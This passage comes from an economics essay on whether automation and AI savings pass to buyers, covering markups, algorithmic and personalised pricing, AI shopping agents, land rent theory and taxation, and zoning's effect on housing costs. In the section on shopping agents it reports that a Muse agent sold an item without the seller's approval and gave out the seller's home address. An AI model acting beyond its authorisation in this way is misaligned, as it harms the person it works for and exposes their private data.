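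The reason buyers became less sensitive to price is less clear. Shoppers redeemed 2.6 billion coupons in 2006 and 1.3 billion in 2019, and adults aged 25 to 54 cut the time they spent buying consumer goods from 3.0 to 2.4 hours a week. Döpper and colleagues suggest that people's time has become more valuable to them. Brand (2021), who found a 25 percent fall in price elasticities across nine grocery categories, points instead to better supply chains, which let shops stock more niche products. Customers who find a product that suits them closely are less likely to switch to a slightly cheaper one.

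If the explanation based on time is right, automation that raises incomes would also raise markups, and buyers would lose part of the cost saving. In Marto's model, richer people are less sensitive to price because finding the cheapest shop takes as much effort as before, while the money saved matters less to them. The supermarket data support this only weakly. Markups rose more where incomes grew more, but differences in income growth explained almost none of the variation in markup growth.

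Döpper and colleagues also estimate that consumer surplus from these goods rose by 39 percent, from $678 to $942 per person per year. The estimated gain comes from changed preferences, so it does not show that buyers received a large share of the saving. In the model, a buyer who cares less about price places a higher dollar value on the same box of cereal. If buyers had kept their 2006 tastes and paid 2019 prices, their surplus would have fallen by 3.7 percent. Consumer surplus in 2019 would have been 18 percent higher if markups had returned to their 2006 level, which is a better guide to what the higher margins cost buyers.

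### Cement, steel and cars

Technology can also change how many firms survive. Cement makers used to heat limestone in kilns more than 100 yards long, which lost much of their heat. Precalciner kilns preheat the raw material, partly with their own exhaust gases, so they are 25 to 35 percent more fuel efficient. They can also produce far more. *Technology and Market Power* (Miller, Osborne and colleagues, 2023) follows the American industry from 1974 to 2019. Total capacity rose by 20 percent, but the number of plants nearly halved. The median HHI, a measure of market concentration, rose from 2,171 to 2,895 in local markets, which is equivalent to going from 4.6 equal-sized competitors to 3.5.

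The price of a tonne of cement, adjusted for inflation, was about the same in 2019 as in 1974. Researchers who simulated the market found that new fuel-saving kilns pushed prices down and plant closures pushed them up by similar amounts. They think the kilns caused most of the closures. A modern plant running at the output of a typical 1974 plant would not cover its costs, so plants that bought the kiln had to expand, and the market had room for fewer of them. The kilns saved fuel quickly, but competitors disappeared over decades, so a study of the first few years would have found that buyers were doing well.

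Even so, cement is a poor example of sellers keeping a huge saving, because median markups rose by only about 5 percent. Since the price held steady, the overall cost of supplying a tonne cannot have fallen much, whatever the kiln saved on fuel.

In steel, by contrast, markups fell between 1963 and 2002. Minimills are much smaller than traditional steelworks and have lower fixed costs, so new firms could enter. Miller's *Rising Market Power* compares this case with five others.

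| Industry | Period | Markups | Prices after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged goods | 2006–2019 | Up | Up 2% |
| Cement | 1974–2019 | Up about 5% | About the same |
| Wholesaling | 1992–2012 | Up | Down |
| Airlines | 1990–2019 | Up | Down, before fees |
| Steel | 1963–2002 | Down | Down |
| Cars | 1980–2018 | Down | Up |

Markups and prices moved in opposite directions in wholesaling, airlines and cars, so a change in markup alone does not show whether buyers benefited. The six industries studied are too few to represent the economy, and researchers chose them partly because they have good data. They do not include hospitals or housing, which matter far more to household budgets.

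Cars are the clearest case of competition reducing margins. Grieco, Murry and Yurukoglu (2023), in *The Evolution of Market Power in the US Automobile Industry*, found that the median Lerner index fell from 0.325 in 1980 to 0.185 in 2018, so the ratio of price to marginal cost fell from about 1.5 to 1.2. Inflation-adjusted prices still rose, because cars became bigger, safer, more powerful and more fuel-efficient. Buyers' share of the total available surplus rose from 62 to 82 percent, and average consumer surplus grew by about $8,000 per household.

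When Grieco and colleagues removed the growth in import competition from their model, consumer surplus fell only slightly or moderately. It fell much more when they removed the improvements in quality and production technology. Buyers received the benefits of cheaper production mostly as better cars. That is a real gain, but a family short of money might have preferred a car of 1980 quality at a lower price.

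### Automation in French factories

The industry studies infer savings over decades. *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2020) examines automation more directly, using French manufacturing data from 1995 to 2017. It compares firms that had already been buying machines from different foreign suppliers. When German machine makers improved, for example, firms with German suppliers had a reason to automate more that was unrelated to their own customers. Simply comparing firms that automate with firms that don't would mislead, because a firm may buy machines when demand for its product is rising anyway.

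In the 2022 revision, the stricter method showed that a 10 percent increase in a firm's automation raised its profits by 8 to 11 percent. The simple comparison gave about 3 percent. Producer prices in an industry were 1 to 2 percent lower for every 10 percent more machinery, but this estimate uses the simple comparison because the data were inadequate for the stricter method. Hourly wages hardly changed, while employment and sales rose.

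Firms did not necessarily keep most of the gain, even though profits rose by a larger percentage than prices fell. Suppose a firm has sales of 100 and profits of 10. A 10 percent rise in profits gives its owners 1, and a price cut of 1 to 2 percent saves its customers 1 to 2. On these numbers, buyers and owners gained roughly similar amounts. Some of the extra profit also came from selling more. Foreign buyers gained too, because the firms' export prices also fell.

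### Pricing software

In all of these cases, technology changed the cost of production, but people still set the prices. AI can also set prices. In the earlier example, a product's cost falls from 40 to 20. Suppose two competing firms had been selling it at cost. If they also hand their pricing to software that makes them act as a single monopolist, the price rises from 40 to 60, so the buyer pays 50 percent more even though the cost has halved.

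The best-known evidence that automated pricing can raise margins comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices. Margins rose by 9 percent on average at adopting stations with local competitors, but did not rise at those without any. Where two stations shared a market, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software and rose by 28 percent if both did. If better demand forecasts explained the increase, isolated stations should have benefited too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition, though it does not show that anyone agreed to fix prices.

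Rent-setting software raises a more direct concern, because competing landlords may share private data through the same supplier, such as RealPage, the largest in the United States. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2024) found that buildings using such software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in slumps, as better-informed landlords would. But it also found signs of coordination, which it estimated added about $25 a month to the average rent in those buildings. The White House Council of Economic Advisers put the figure at $70 in December 2024. Either amount matters to a tenant, but the gap between them shows how much the estimate depends on the model.

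The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and in November 2025 proposed a settlement that would bar the company from using competitors' private data to set current rents and let it train its models only on private data at least a year old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. In 2025 New York banned software that coordinates rents, and a California law in force since January 2026 restricts shared pricing algorithms in all industries. These rules target shared information, so they would do little about the German case if each station's software learned independently that undercutting the neighbour is unprofitable. According to an article on The Sling, a competition policy site, common pricing algorithms can produce monopoly prices even in unconcentrated markets. If so, a merger authority that looks at market shares would miss the problem.

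### A different price for each customer

A seller that knows its customers well enough can keep a whole cost saving without coordinating with other sellers. Suppose the earlier monopolist, facing demand p = 100 − q, can charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay. When its unit cost falls from 40 to 20, its sales rise from 60 units to 80 and its profit rises from 1,800 to 3,200. The 60 existing buyers pay what they paid before, so pass-through to them is zero, and the 20 new buyers pay everything the product is worth to them.

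No real seller knows this much. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Dubé and Misra used data from a recruitment website that tested random prices on its business customers, and estimated that personalised prices would raise profits by 19 percent over the best single price. Customers as a group would lose, but more than 60 percent of them would pay less, because a seller that can identify price-sensitive customers gives them discounts. Whether poor households gain depends on whether they shop around. A seller may still be able to overcharge a poor person who has no car and only one shop nearby, because that person can't easily buy elsewhere.

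Bharwani, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI for American Households*, a report from the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, argue that AI is already expanding surveillance-based pricing and raising the cost of travel. Better prediction plausibly makes such pricing more common, but that alone would not show that average prices have risen, because many customers get discounts. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Disclosure lets customers look elsewhere, which helps if there are other sellers and the search is worth the time.

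### Software that shops for the buyer

With AI, that search could take almost no effort. In *AI may prove disinflationary because agents can negotiate contracts and deals* (Pringle, 2026), Jeremy Siegel, an emeritus professor of finance at the Wharton School, argues that banks, insurers and phone companies have long profited from customers who stay with a bad deal because switching is a nuisance. He calls these firms "inertial monopolies". An AI agent that compares offers, negotiates and switches providers would remove the nuisance. More than 25 years ago, Siegel expected the internet to sharpen competition, but he admits that the results were mixed because people still had to do the work themselves.

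His argument fits the supermarket evidence well. If shoppers became less sensitive to price because their time grew more valuable, an agent that shops without using their time should make them more sensitive again. In the simulations by Döpper and colleagues, falling price sensitivity alone raised the Lerner index by 15 percent. If agents reversed that increase and the index fell from 0.60 to about 0.52, prices would fall by roughly a sixth at the same production cost. The effect would be smaller if Brand is right that shoppers are less sensitive to price because they have products they like better, since an agent that follows its owner's tastes wouldn't switch brands either.

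Agents can only choose among existing sellers, so they would help more with car insurance than with the only hospital in town. Many firms now offer low prices to new customers and recover the money from loyal ones. If everyone switches every year, firms will probably stop making these offers. Careful shoppers would pay more than they do today, and everyone else would pay less. A company that supplies the agent might also take payment from sellers for steering customers to them.

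There is little evidence on how well AI agents shop. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, let AI agents buy from one another in a simulated market. The buying agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. Those models are already old, and newer ones may compare more offers before buying, but agents with this habit would reward fast sellers instead of cheap ones. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that can make payments. Pringle reports that within weeks a Muse agent had sold an item in Toronto without the seller's approval and given the buyer the seller's home address. Such mistakes are weak evidence about prices, but they will affect how many people let an agent move their savings or cancel their insurance.

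### What competition policy can do

Competition authorities can block mergers, prosecute price-fixing and stop dominant firms from shutting out rivals. Economists disagree about whether weak enforcement has caused markups to rise. Miller, a former chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division who also consults for private companies, reads the industry studies as evidence that technology was the main cause. Others, including Baker and Scott Morton, think enforcement has been too weak. Miller still sees a case for strict enforcement in the future, because technology that favours large firms leaves fewer firms in each market, which makes collusion and mergers more harmful.

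AI may favour large firms in industries where a company has to build its own expensive system before it can compete, as a cement maker has to buy a kiln. It may favour small firms where, for example, a two-person accounting firm can rent the work of a whole department, much as minimills let smaller producers enter steelmaking. Buyers would gain the most from keeping markets open in the second kind of industry, where new firms could enter cheaply if incumbents did not stop them.

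The sums at stake in ordinary retail are moderate. Returning packaged-goods markups to their 2006 level would have been worth about $170 per person to buyers in 2019 and cost sellers about $130, according to Döpper and colleagues. Forcing prices down to production cost would have given buyers more than twice as much, but sellers would have had nothing left to pay for factories, research or the machines that lowered the cost. Competition policy can also do little when margins rise because shoppers stop comparing prices, since no merger or agreement is involved and charging what loyal customers will pay is generally legal.

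More competition could slow automation in some industries. Macher, Miller and Osborne (2021), in *Finding Mr. Schumpeter*, found that American cement plants were more likely to install the new fuel-saving kiln where they had few competitors nearby, perhaps because a plant with a secure local market could count on selling the extra output. An authority that had preserved every small plant might have kept margins lower but fuel costs higher. High fuel prices also encouraged adoption.

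Competition law cannot remove some sources of market power. American antitrust law generally does not override state licensing rules that keep new sellers out, and no authority can create more land next to a busy railway station.

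## Land rent when other things become cheap

A flat beside a busy railway station rents for more than an identical flat an hour away, even though both cost the same to build. The difference is land rent. Cheaper construction doesn't remove it, and it may grow if people use what they save on other goods to bid for the better location. David Ricardo and Henry George, who worked out much of the theory in the nineteenth century, drew different conclusions about whether technology raises land rent.

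### Ricardo's theory

The English economist David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), defined rent as payment for the "original and indestructible powers of the soil", which excludes what a farmer pays for barns, drains and fences. In his example, the same labour and equipment produce 100 quarters of corn on the best land, 90 on the next best and 80 on the worst (a quarter is eight bushels). While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays rent. Once a growing population needs the 90-quarter land as well, a farmer would pay up to 10 quarters to farm the best land instead, so its owner can charge 10. When the 80-quarter land is also needed, rent rises to 20 quarters on the best land and 10 on the 90-quarter land.

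The price of corn has to cover the cost of growing it on the worst land in use, where farmers pay no rent. Ricardo concluded that "a rent is paid because corn is high", and that corn would cost just as much if landlords gave up their rents. Likewise, a café by the station pays a high rent because customers there will pay more for coffee. If the landlord lowered the rent, the café's owner would keep the savings and charge the same for coffee.

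Distance from the centre affects rents in a city much as fertility affects rents on farms. Suppose each kilometre from the centre costs a household $50 a month in fares and time, and the city has to stretch 20 kilometres out to house everyone. A flat in the centre saves $1,000 a month in travel compared with one at the edge, so it rents for $1,000 more.

Ricardo thought better farming would lower rents at first. In his example, an improvement lets a country grow all its corn on the two better grades of land, so farmers abandon the worst grade, and rent on the best land falls from 20 quarters to 10. Rents recover only once the population grows enough to need the worst land again, which he expected to take a long time.

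### George's argument

Henry George, an American journalist and reformer, thought that technology raises rent even if the population never grows. George, in *Progress and Poverty* (1879), set out to explain why poverty persisted while production soared. His argument, mostly in the chapter *The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth*, runs as follows:

1. Producing wealth takes labour and land, and private owners hold all the useful land.
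2. A labour-saving invention lets the same workers produce more.
3. People's wants have no limit, so they use the invention to get more things instead of working less.
4. All wealth comes from land in the end, so producing more of it takes more land, and producers move on to worse land.
5. Rent is the difference between good land and the worst land in use, so rent rises. Wages depend on what a worker could earn on that worst land, so they do not rise.

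George supported the claim about wants with the example of a man he knew of who used to fry his own bacon. Once rich, the man kept a town house that filled a whole block, several country houses and a private racetrack. George reckoned that the man used at least a thousand times as much land as before.

George also gave a numerical example. The worst land in use yields 20, and an invention cuts the labour needed for any output by a tenth. Land that would have yielded 18 now yields 20 for the same effort. If production spreads onto that land, workers still earn 20 and landowners get the whole gain. But George admitted that the result depends on how much land of each quality is available. If land that used to yield 19 can employ all the displaced workers, landowners and workers share the gain about equally. If even the land that used to yield 18 can't employ them all, wages fall. In the extreme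 case, where machines do all the work, he thought "rent would take everything" and people without land would live at the mercy of landowners.

American production workers' real wages rose 23-fold between 1826 and 2010, which refutes the claim that wages cannot rise. Henry George's own evidence was mostly about rents. He cited an estimate that English farmland rented for 14 times as much wheat as 500 years earlier, but this is weak evidence of how much workers gained over the same period. Francis Walker objected in *Henry George's Social Fallacies* (1883) that even John Stuart Mill, who considered rent a serious drain on society, never thought it would take the entire gain from progress.

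One can still defend the weaker claim that technology raises rent, which takes some of the gain from people who own no land. This claim depends mainly on George's fourth premise, because rent rises more if people spend their gains on things that need land. A richer family may buy a bigger garden, which needs land, or more software, which needs hardly any.

### A model in which rent can rise or fall

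*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) formalizes this dependence. In its model, people buy automated goods, the use of land, and other goods that automation does not affect. The amount of land is fixed, and automated goods use none of it. The economy has resources M, which can go into making automated goods or other goods.

Song assumes that people get satisfaction b × log(land) from land and g × log(other goods) from other goods, where b and g are the weights they place on each. An extra unit therefore adds less satisfaction the more someone already has. A person divides money between land and other goods so that the last dollar brings the same satisfaction from both:

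b ÷ (spending on land) = g ÷ (spending on other goods)

Spending on land is therefore b ÷ g times spending on other goods. If everyone has the same b and g, this also holds for the economy as a whole. Resources that do not go into automated goods go into other goods, so total spending on other goods is M minus spending on automated goods. Rent does not use up any of M, because it only moves money from tenants to landowners. So:

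total land rent = (b ÷ g) × (M − spending on automated goods)

With M = 100 and b = g, the formula gives these results:

| Spending on automated goods | Spending on other goods | Land rent | Rent as a share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 38% |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 44% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 33% |

If spending on automated goods starts at 40, automation raises rent only if total spending on them falls below 40. A lower price doesn't guarantee this, because people may buy so much more that their total spending rises. When the price of a good halves, total spending on it falls only if people buy less than twice as much.

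When automation makes something cheaper, people sometimes spend less on it and sometimes more. Families in rich countries spend a much smaller share of their income on food than they did a century ago, so mechanised farming freed money for other things, including land. With AI, the price per token has fallen sharply, but total spending has grown. If people always spent more on automated goods as they became cheaper, Song's formula implies that rents would fall.

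George's premise that wants are unlimited therefore has the opposite effect in this model. If people always want more automated goods, resources stay in use making them, which holds rent down. Rent rises when people have had enough of those goods and spend the savings on something else. The two theories differ because all of George's goods need land, while Song's automated goods need none. Even if automated goods became free, rent in the example would reach only 100, or half of all spending.

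### Tenants and owners

In this example, the figures in the table are averages per household, and every household has resources of 100 and buys the same automated goods. A tenant who owns no land spends 40 on automated goods and divides the remaining 60 equally between land and other goods. Automation then cuts the cost of the automated goods to 20, leaving the tenant 80 to divide equally between land and other goods. But land rent has risen by a third, so the tenant pays 10 more for the same space, which is half of the 20 saved on automated goods.

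A household that owns and lives on an average amount of land keeps the full 20. Its land has become more expensive too, but the household pays the rent to itself. The tenant's loss depends on how much weight people give to land. If b were a quarter of g, higher rent would take a fifth of the tenant's saving.

Homeowners do not all benefit equally when house values rise. Someone who stays in a paid-off house gains little except a larger inheritance to leave. Someone who sells and moves to a cheaper place gains a lot. A family that needs a bigger home may lose, because the price of the larger house has risen by more dollars than the price of the one they are selling. Young people who have yet to buy are mostly in the same position as tenants.

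The outcome is worse for tenants if the sellers of automated goods have market power, which Song leaves out. If production becomes cheaper as before but sellers keep charging 40, they take 20 as profit. With this profit added to the model, rent still rises to 80, because shareholders spend their profits on land and other goods. A tenant without shares still has only 60 left after buying automated goods, and can afford a quarter less space than before automation. The saving goes to shareholders and landowners.

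Song also leaves out new building and migration. When rents rise, builders can put more homes on the same land if the rules let them, and tenants can move to cheaper towns. Both responses reduce the burden on tenants, while newcomers to a successful city add to it. The model also omits wages, so it doesn't cover tenants who lose income to automation before their rent rises. Song tested the formula only on simulated economies, so historical evidence is needed to check whether rents behave this way.

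### Land prices since 1870

*No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) collects house prices for 14 advanced economies from 1870 to 2012. Adjusted for inflation, prices stayed about the same from the nineteenth century to the mid-twentieth, then rose strongly. Rising land prices explain about 80 percent of the increase since the Second World War, and construction costs explain little of it. A 2015 version of the paper estimated that land prices had roughly doubled in the previous 30 years.

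Land prices before 1950 are hard to reconcile with George. Electricity, tractors and assembly lines saved enormous amounts of labour, yet land prices did not rise after adjusting for inflation, and they fell sharply relative to pay. The 2014 version of *No price like home* argues that falling transport costs expanded the supply of usable land in those decades and held its price down. If this is right, technology increased the demand for land by making people richer, but also increased the supply by making distant land usable.

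The rise after 1950 fits George better, but it is weaker evidence about rent than it looks because the figures measure land prices. The price of a plot depends on the rent buyers expect and the return they could get elsewhere. Land that earns $1,000 a year is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants a 5 percent return and $40,000 to one who will accept 2.5 percent. Falling interest rates can therefore double land prices without raising rents. Many governments also tightened building rules during these decades, which makes it hard to separate the effect of technology from that of policy.

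### Railways, remote work and driverless cars

George knew that new land would help workers. He imagined an unclaimed island rising from the English Channel, where anyone could earn ten shillings a day, and argued that it would raise wages throughout England to ten shillings and lower rents.

Cheap transport has a similar effect. In the 20-kilometre city described earlier, suppose a railway halves the cost of travel to $25 a month for each kilometre. A flat in the centre then rents for $500 more than one at the edge, instead of $1,000. If newcomers fill the city out to 40 kilometres, the difference returns to $1,000. Tenants in the centre pay what they paid before the railway, but many more people can live within reach of its jobs, and landowners between 20 and 40 kilometres out collect city rents for the first time.

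London's history resembles the second half of this example. In *The Making of the Modern Metropolis*, Heblich, Redding and Sturm (2020) used data from 1801 to 1921 to show that steam railways first separated home from work on a large scale. When they simulated London without its railways, its population fell by up to 51.5 percent, the value of its land and buildings by up to 53.3 percent, and the number of people commuting into its historical centre by more than 300,000.

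The railways therefore made London's property far more valuable in total, as George would have predicted. But they raised the population by nearly the same proportion, so property value per resident was only about 4 percent higher than it would have been without them. Landowners gained mostly because London had more residents, and the newcomers had presumably moved there because the city offered them something better than they had elsewhere.

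Remote work could open up more land than railways did. In the example, going to the office twice a week instead of five times cuts travel costs to $20 a month per kilometre and the extra rent in the centre from $1,000 to $400. People who never commute can live anywhere. But the jobs people can do from home on a computer are also among the easiest for AI to take over. And if AI makes it more profitable to live near other talented people, as Tyler Cowen suggested, the best-paid workers will still compete for homes in a few cities.

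Driverless cars would make long journeys less tiresome, since passengers could work or sleep. However, cars need much more land than trains to carry the same number of people. If cheaper travel puts more cars on the same roads, some of them empty, congestion could use up much of the time saved. Driverless cars therefore seem most likely to open up land around smaller cities with spare road space, where rents are already lower. Neither remote work nor driverless cars will help much if local rules prevent building on the land they bring within reach.

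Rents in San Francisco have recently shown the effects of both falling and returning demand. Asking rents fell by roughly a quarter in the first year of the pandemic, when many technology workers became able to work from anywhere. In 2025, rents rose faster than in almost any other large American city, as AI companies hired and leased offices. Part of that rise was a recovery from the earlier fall.

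The rise in San Francisco rents has little to do with the mechanism in Song's model, because AI had not yet made most goods cheaper. Workers at AI companies had more money to spend and wanted to live near their offices, so other tenants faced higher rents before automation had saved them much. For a tenant who pays $3,000 a month in rent and spends $50,000 a year on everything else, a 10 percent rent increase would cancel a 7 percent fall in all other prices. But a boom in one city is weak evidence about rents nationwide, because people who move to San Francisco leave homes behind in other places, which eases rents in those places.

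### Taxing land value

George's remedy was to tax land so heavily that its rent would go to the public. Such a tax should not make tenants pay more. Ricardo had already explained why for farmland. The worst land in use earns no rent, so it pays no tax. The cost of growing corn there sets the price of corn, so the tax does not change that price, and better land cannot earn more rent. In a city, landlords already charge as much as tenants will pay. A tax on land value does not change the number of tenants or flats, so a landlord who tried to add it to the rent would lose the tenant and still owe the tax.

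Unlike a tax on land rent, a tax on buildings falls partly on tenants, because builders can hold off building until rents have risen enough to cover it. A land tax can also raise prices if it doesn't depend on the land's rent. Ricardo pointed out that a tax on all cultivated land, however poor, raises the cost of growing food on the worst land in use, and so raises the price of food.

Taxing land value has unusually broad support among economists. Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism* lists Milton Friedman and Joseph Stiglitz, who agreed on little else, among its supporters. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood recommend heavy taxes on the rents of fixed resources such as unimproved land. They expect these taxes to matter more as AI reduces the share of income that comes from work.

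Altman (2021) relied on the same reasoning. He proposed an American Equity Fund that would collect 2.5 percent of the value of all privately held land each year, and the same percentage of the value of large companies, paid in shares. The fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen. He valued American land at $30 trillion, assumed that this would double in a decade and that the tax would then lower it by 15 percent, and arrived at about $13,500 a year for each of 250 million adults. On these assumptions, land would provide about $5,100 of the payment. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, partly funded by AI companies.

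The assumed 15 percent fall in land values looks too small. Suppose a plot earns $5,000 a year in rent and buyers want a 5 percent return, so it sells for $100,000. If the plot is then taxed at 2.5 percent of its value each year, buyers need the rent to be 7.5 percent of the price, and the price falls by a third to about $67,000. The fall would be only 15 percent if buyers wanted a return of about 14 percent from rent, which is far more than land usually earns. If land values fell by a third, the tax would provide each adult with about $4,000 a year instead of $5,100, which is still a useful sum. Introducing the tax gradually would soften the initial drop in prices.

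The tax doesn't change tenants' rent, so they would benefit from the payment. In the example with tenants and owners, a government that collected all land rent and shared it equally would put the tenant in the same position as the household with average land, which kept its whole saving. Landlords might take back some of the payment by raising rents. In Song's model, this happens only if the people who receive the money spend more of an extra dollar on land than the people who pay it. They might, since poorer households spend a larger share of their budgets on housing.

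Valuing the land is the main practical difficulty, because most sales combine land with a building. The usual method is to estimate the building's value and subtract it from the price. If a city property sells for $1 million and its building is worth $200,000, a 10 percent error in the building's value changes the land value by only 2.5 percent. If a rural warehouse accounts for $900,000 of a $1 million sale, the same percentage error changes the land value by 90 percent. Valuations should therefore be most reliable in expensive cities, where most of the land rent is. Altman suggested using federal assessors, or local ones who would have to revalue a whole area when sale prices differed too much from their estimates. He conceded that the government might also have to tax buildings, at a lower rate, which would again leave tenants paying part of the tax.

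At the GovAI seminar, William Gale liked the spirit of the proposal but worried that people would avoid the tax by moving their money into gold, art and yachts. This is a serious problem for the tax on companies but matters much less for the tax on land, because when an owner sells a plot, the buyer has to pay the tax.

The tax is politically difficult because existing owners would bear nearly all of its cost. Later buyers would pay a lower price that made up for the tax, but a couple who bought at the full price a year earlier could owe more on their mortgage than their home was worth. Altman told the seminar that about half of Americans own no shares or land. The proportion without land is smaller, since roughly two thirds of American households own their homes, and these homeowners could easily outvote the rest. Many of them are retired and have valuable land but little income. In one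 case in Song's model, landowners have little else, and sharing out the land equally makes access to land and other goods less equal.

Altman wanted to phase the tax in, with the full rate applying only once the economy had grown by 50 percent. This would give owners time to adjust, but land prices would start to fall as soon as buyers expected the tax. A government could instead tax only increases in land value after the law passed. Existing owners would not be taxed on the value they had already paid for, and the tax would raise little unless land became much more valuable, as Altman expects.

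## Building rules and the price of housing

Buyers of land are often paying partly for permission to build on it. Zoning, the local law that sets what owners may build on each plot, can keep the number of homes well below what the land could hold. A plot with permission for ten flats sells for much more than the same plot with permission for one house. The price of a home therefore combines the cost of construction, the price the land would have if its owner could build freely, and an extra amount caused by limits on building.

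Suppose a new home sells for $600,000, construction costs $300,000 and the land would cost $100,000 without restrictions. The remaining gap of $200,000 is an economic rent that usually goes to the owner of the plot. In a paper for the Aspen Institute, Potter (2025) puts construction at around 60 percent of the price of a new single-family home in the United States. Halving that cost would make the average new home 30 percent cheaper if the land cost and the gap stayed the same. But most new homes are built where permits are easy to get, so the average probably understates the gap in cities like San Francisco.

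Researchers often measure the gap between a home's price and the cost of construction plus land at an ordinary price. Louie, Mondragon and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Inequality and Understanding Housing Markets*, argue that land's share of the price can grow without any regulation. When land gets more expensive, builders use less of it, for instance by building upwards. If land is limited, its share stays constant only if each 1 percent rise in the price of land relative to construction makes builders use 1 percent less land relative to construction. If they cut back by less, richer residents push up land's share even where anyone may build anything. A large gap shows that homes are scarce where people want to live, but showing that rules caused the scarcity takes other evidence.

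### Two cities with the same rise in demand

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by 1 percent. Suppose automation raises incomes by 20 percent in two cities, and residents go on spending the same share of their income on housing. Total spending on housing also rises by 20 percent. Spending is price times quantity, so the percentage rises in price and quantity must add up to about 20. If the elasticity is e, quantity rises e times as fast as price, which gives

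rise in price = rise in spending ÷ (1 + e)

| City | Supply elasticity | Rise in price | Rise in the amount of housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 3 | 5% | 15% |
| Restrictive | 0.25 | 16% | 4% |

Relative to income, housing becomes about 13 percent cheaper in the flexible city and only 3 percent cheaper in the restrictive one. Some people would probably move from the restrictive city to the flexible one, which would narrow the price gap between them.

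### Cheaper construction where permits are scarce

Higher incomes raise demand for homes, while cheaper construction lowers the cost of supplying them. The $600,000 home in the earlier example costs $300,000 to build, and the same home sells for $400,000 in a city that lets anyone build. If robots cut the construction cost to $150,000, competition among builders in that city would lower the price to about $250,000, or somewhat more if people use their savings to bid for land.

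In the restrictive city, the price stays at $600,000 because neither the number of permits nor the number of families who want the homes has changed. The gap between the price and the construction cost grows from $200,000 to $350,000. Landowners collect the extra $150,000, and buyers save nothing.

Few cities fix the number of permits so rigidly. A larger gap gives developers more reason to apply, hire lawyers and offer the council a new park, so the council would approve some extra homes. Families who already own a house could also extend it more cheaply where the rules allow it.

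*Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research showing that construction costs explain little of the difference in house prices between American cities. But they explain part of the national trend, because construction has not become cheaper. After inflation, the cost of building a basic one-storey house rose by 18 percent between 1985 and 2021. New homes sell for about twice as much as in 1960, while cars have become 60 percent cheaper.

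### Why building did not get cheaper

Value added per American construction worker fell by about 40 percent in the 50 years to 2020, while productivity in the whole economy doubled, according to Goolsbee and Syverson (2023) in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*. They doubted that bad statistics could account for the fall. Physical output per worker stagnated too, and builders got less output from the same materials. States with more productive builders did not gain a larger share of national construction, although efficient producers usually take business from inefficient ones. Garcia and Molloy (2023), in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, tested whether statisticians had overlooked improvements in building quality and found that productivity growth was weak even after generous allowances for quality.

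The history collected by D'Amico and colleagues makes it doubtful that the Baumol effect explains the price of housing, even though a building site is harder to mechanise than a factory. Homes built per worker hardly changed from 1900 to the mid-1930s, then rose steeply until about 1970, often faster than output per worker in car making. During this period, builders such as William Levitt put up whole suburbs of nearly identical houses. Then productivity fell. A general contractor's employee produced about 0.96 homes a year in 1939 and 0.98 in 2022, while a car worker's output rose from about 5 cars a year to 25. Homes have grown larger, and more of the industry now does renovations, but adjusting for both would at best make construction productivity flat since 1970.

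D'Amico and colleagues think local rules stopped the progress by keeping projects small. In their model, a project of b homes wins approval with this probability:

chance of approval = (b₀ ÷ b)^r

Here b₀ is a project size small enough to be sure of approval, and r, between 0 and 1, measures how strict the regulator is. If b₀ is 1 and r is 0.5, a project of 100 homes has a 10 percent chance of approval, and a project of 4 homes has a 50 percent chance. A developer would build 10 homes on average by proposing all 100 together, but 50 by splitting them into 25 projects of 4.

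But 25 sites are harder to supervise than one, so the typical builder stays small. A small builder can spread the cost of a new machine or design over only a few homes, so it buys fewer machines and designs. By contrast, when licences keep firms out of an industry, the remaining firms grow and have more reason to invest. Limits on projects therefore hurt buyers by reducing the number of homes and by making homes more expensive to build.

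Home builders are small. Two fifths of employees in new single-family construction work in firms with fewer than five people, compared with 2 percent in manufacturing. Builders with at least 500 employees produce four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. D'Amico and colleagues calculate that if half of this relationship is causal, home builders would be about 60 percent more productive with manufacturing's mix of firm sizes. The one-half share is an assumption to allow for the fact that some builders are large because they were already productive.

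The measured link between regulation and productivity is much smaller. A difference in strictness like that between Atlanta and San Francisco is associated with only about 5 percent lower revenue per employee. Expensive homes may inflate revenue in strict places and hide some of the effect. Strict rules in many places may also discourage inventors from developing machines that builders everywhere, including Atlanta, could use. This fits the sharp rise in patents per employee in manufacturing after 1970 and the decline in construction, but a comparison between cities cannot test it.

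Goldman Sachs estimates that tighter regulation cut construction productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points a year, according to *3 Major Factors Limiting American Construction Productivity* (2026) from the National Association of Home Builders, a trade association that lobbies against such rules. If the loss lasted from 1965 to 2025, productivity is now about a third lower than it would have been. That would explain a good part of the stagnation, though the estimate depends on separating the effect of regulation from that of everything else that changed in those decades.

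### Factory-built homes

A factory can avoid the problem of small sites by building the same home thousands of times indoors. American factories shipped more than half a million mobile homes in 1972, when builders started about 1.3 million single-family houses on site. In recent years they have shipped only around 100,000 a year.

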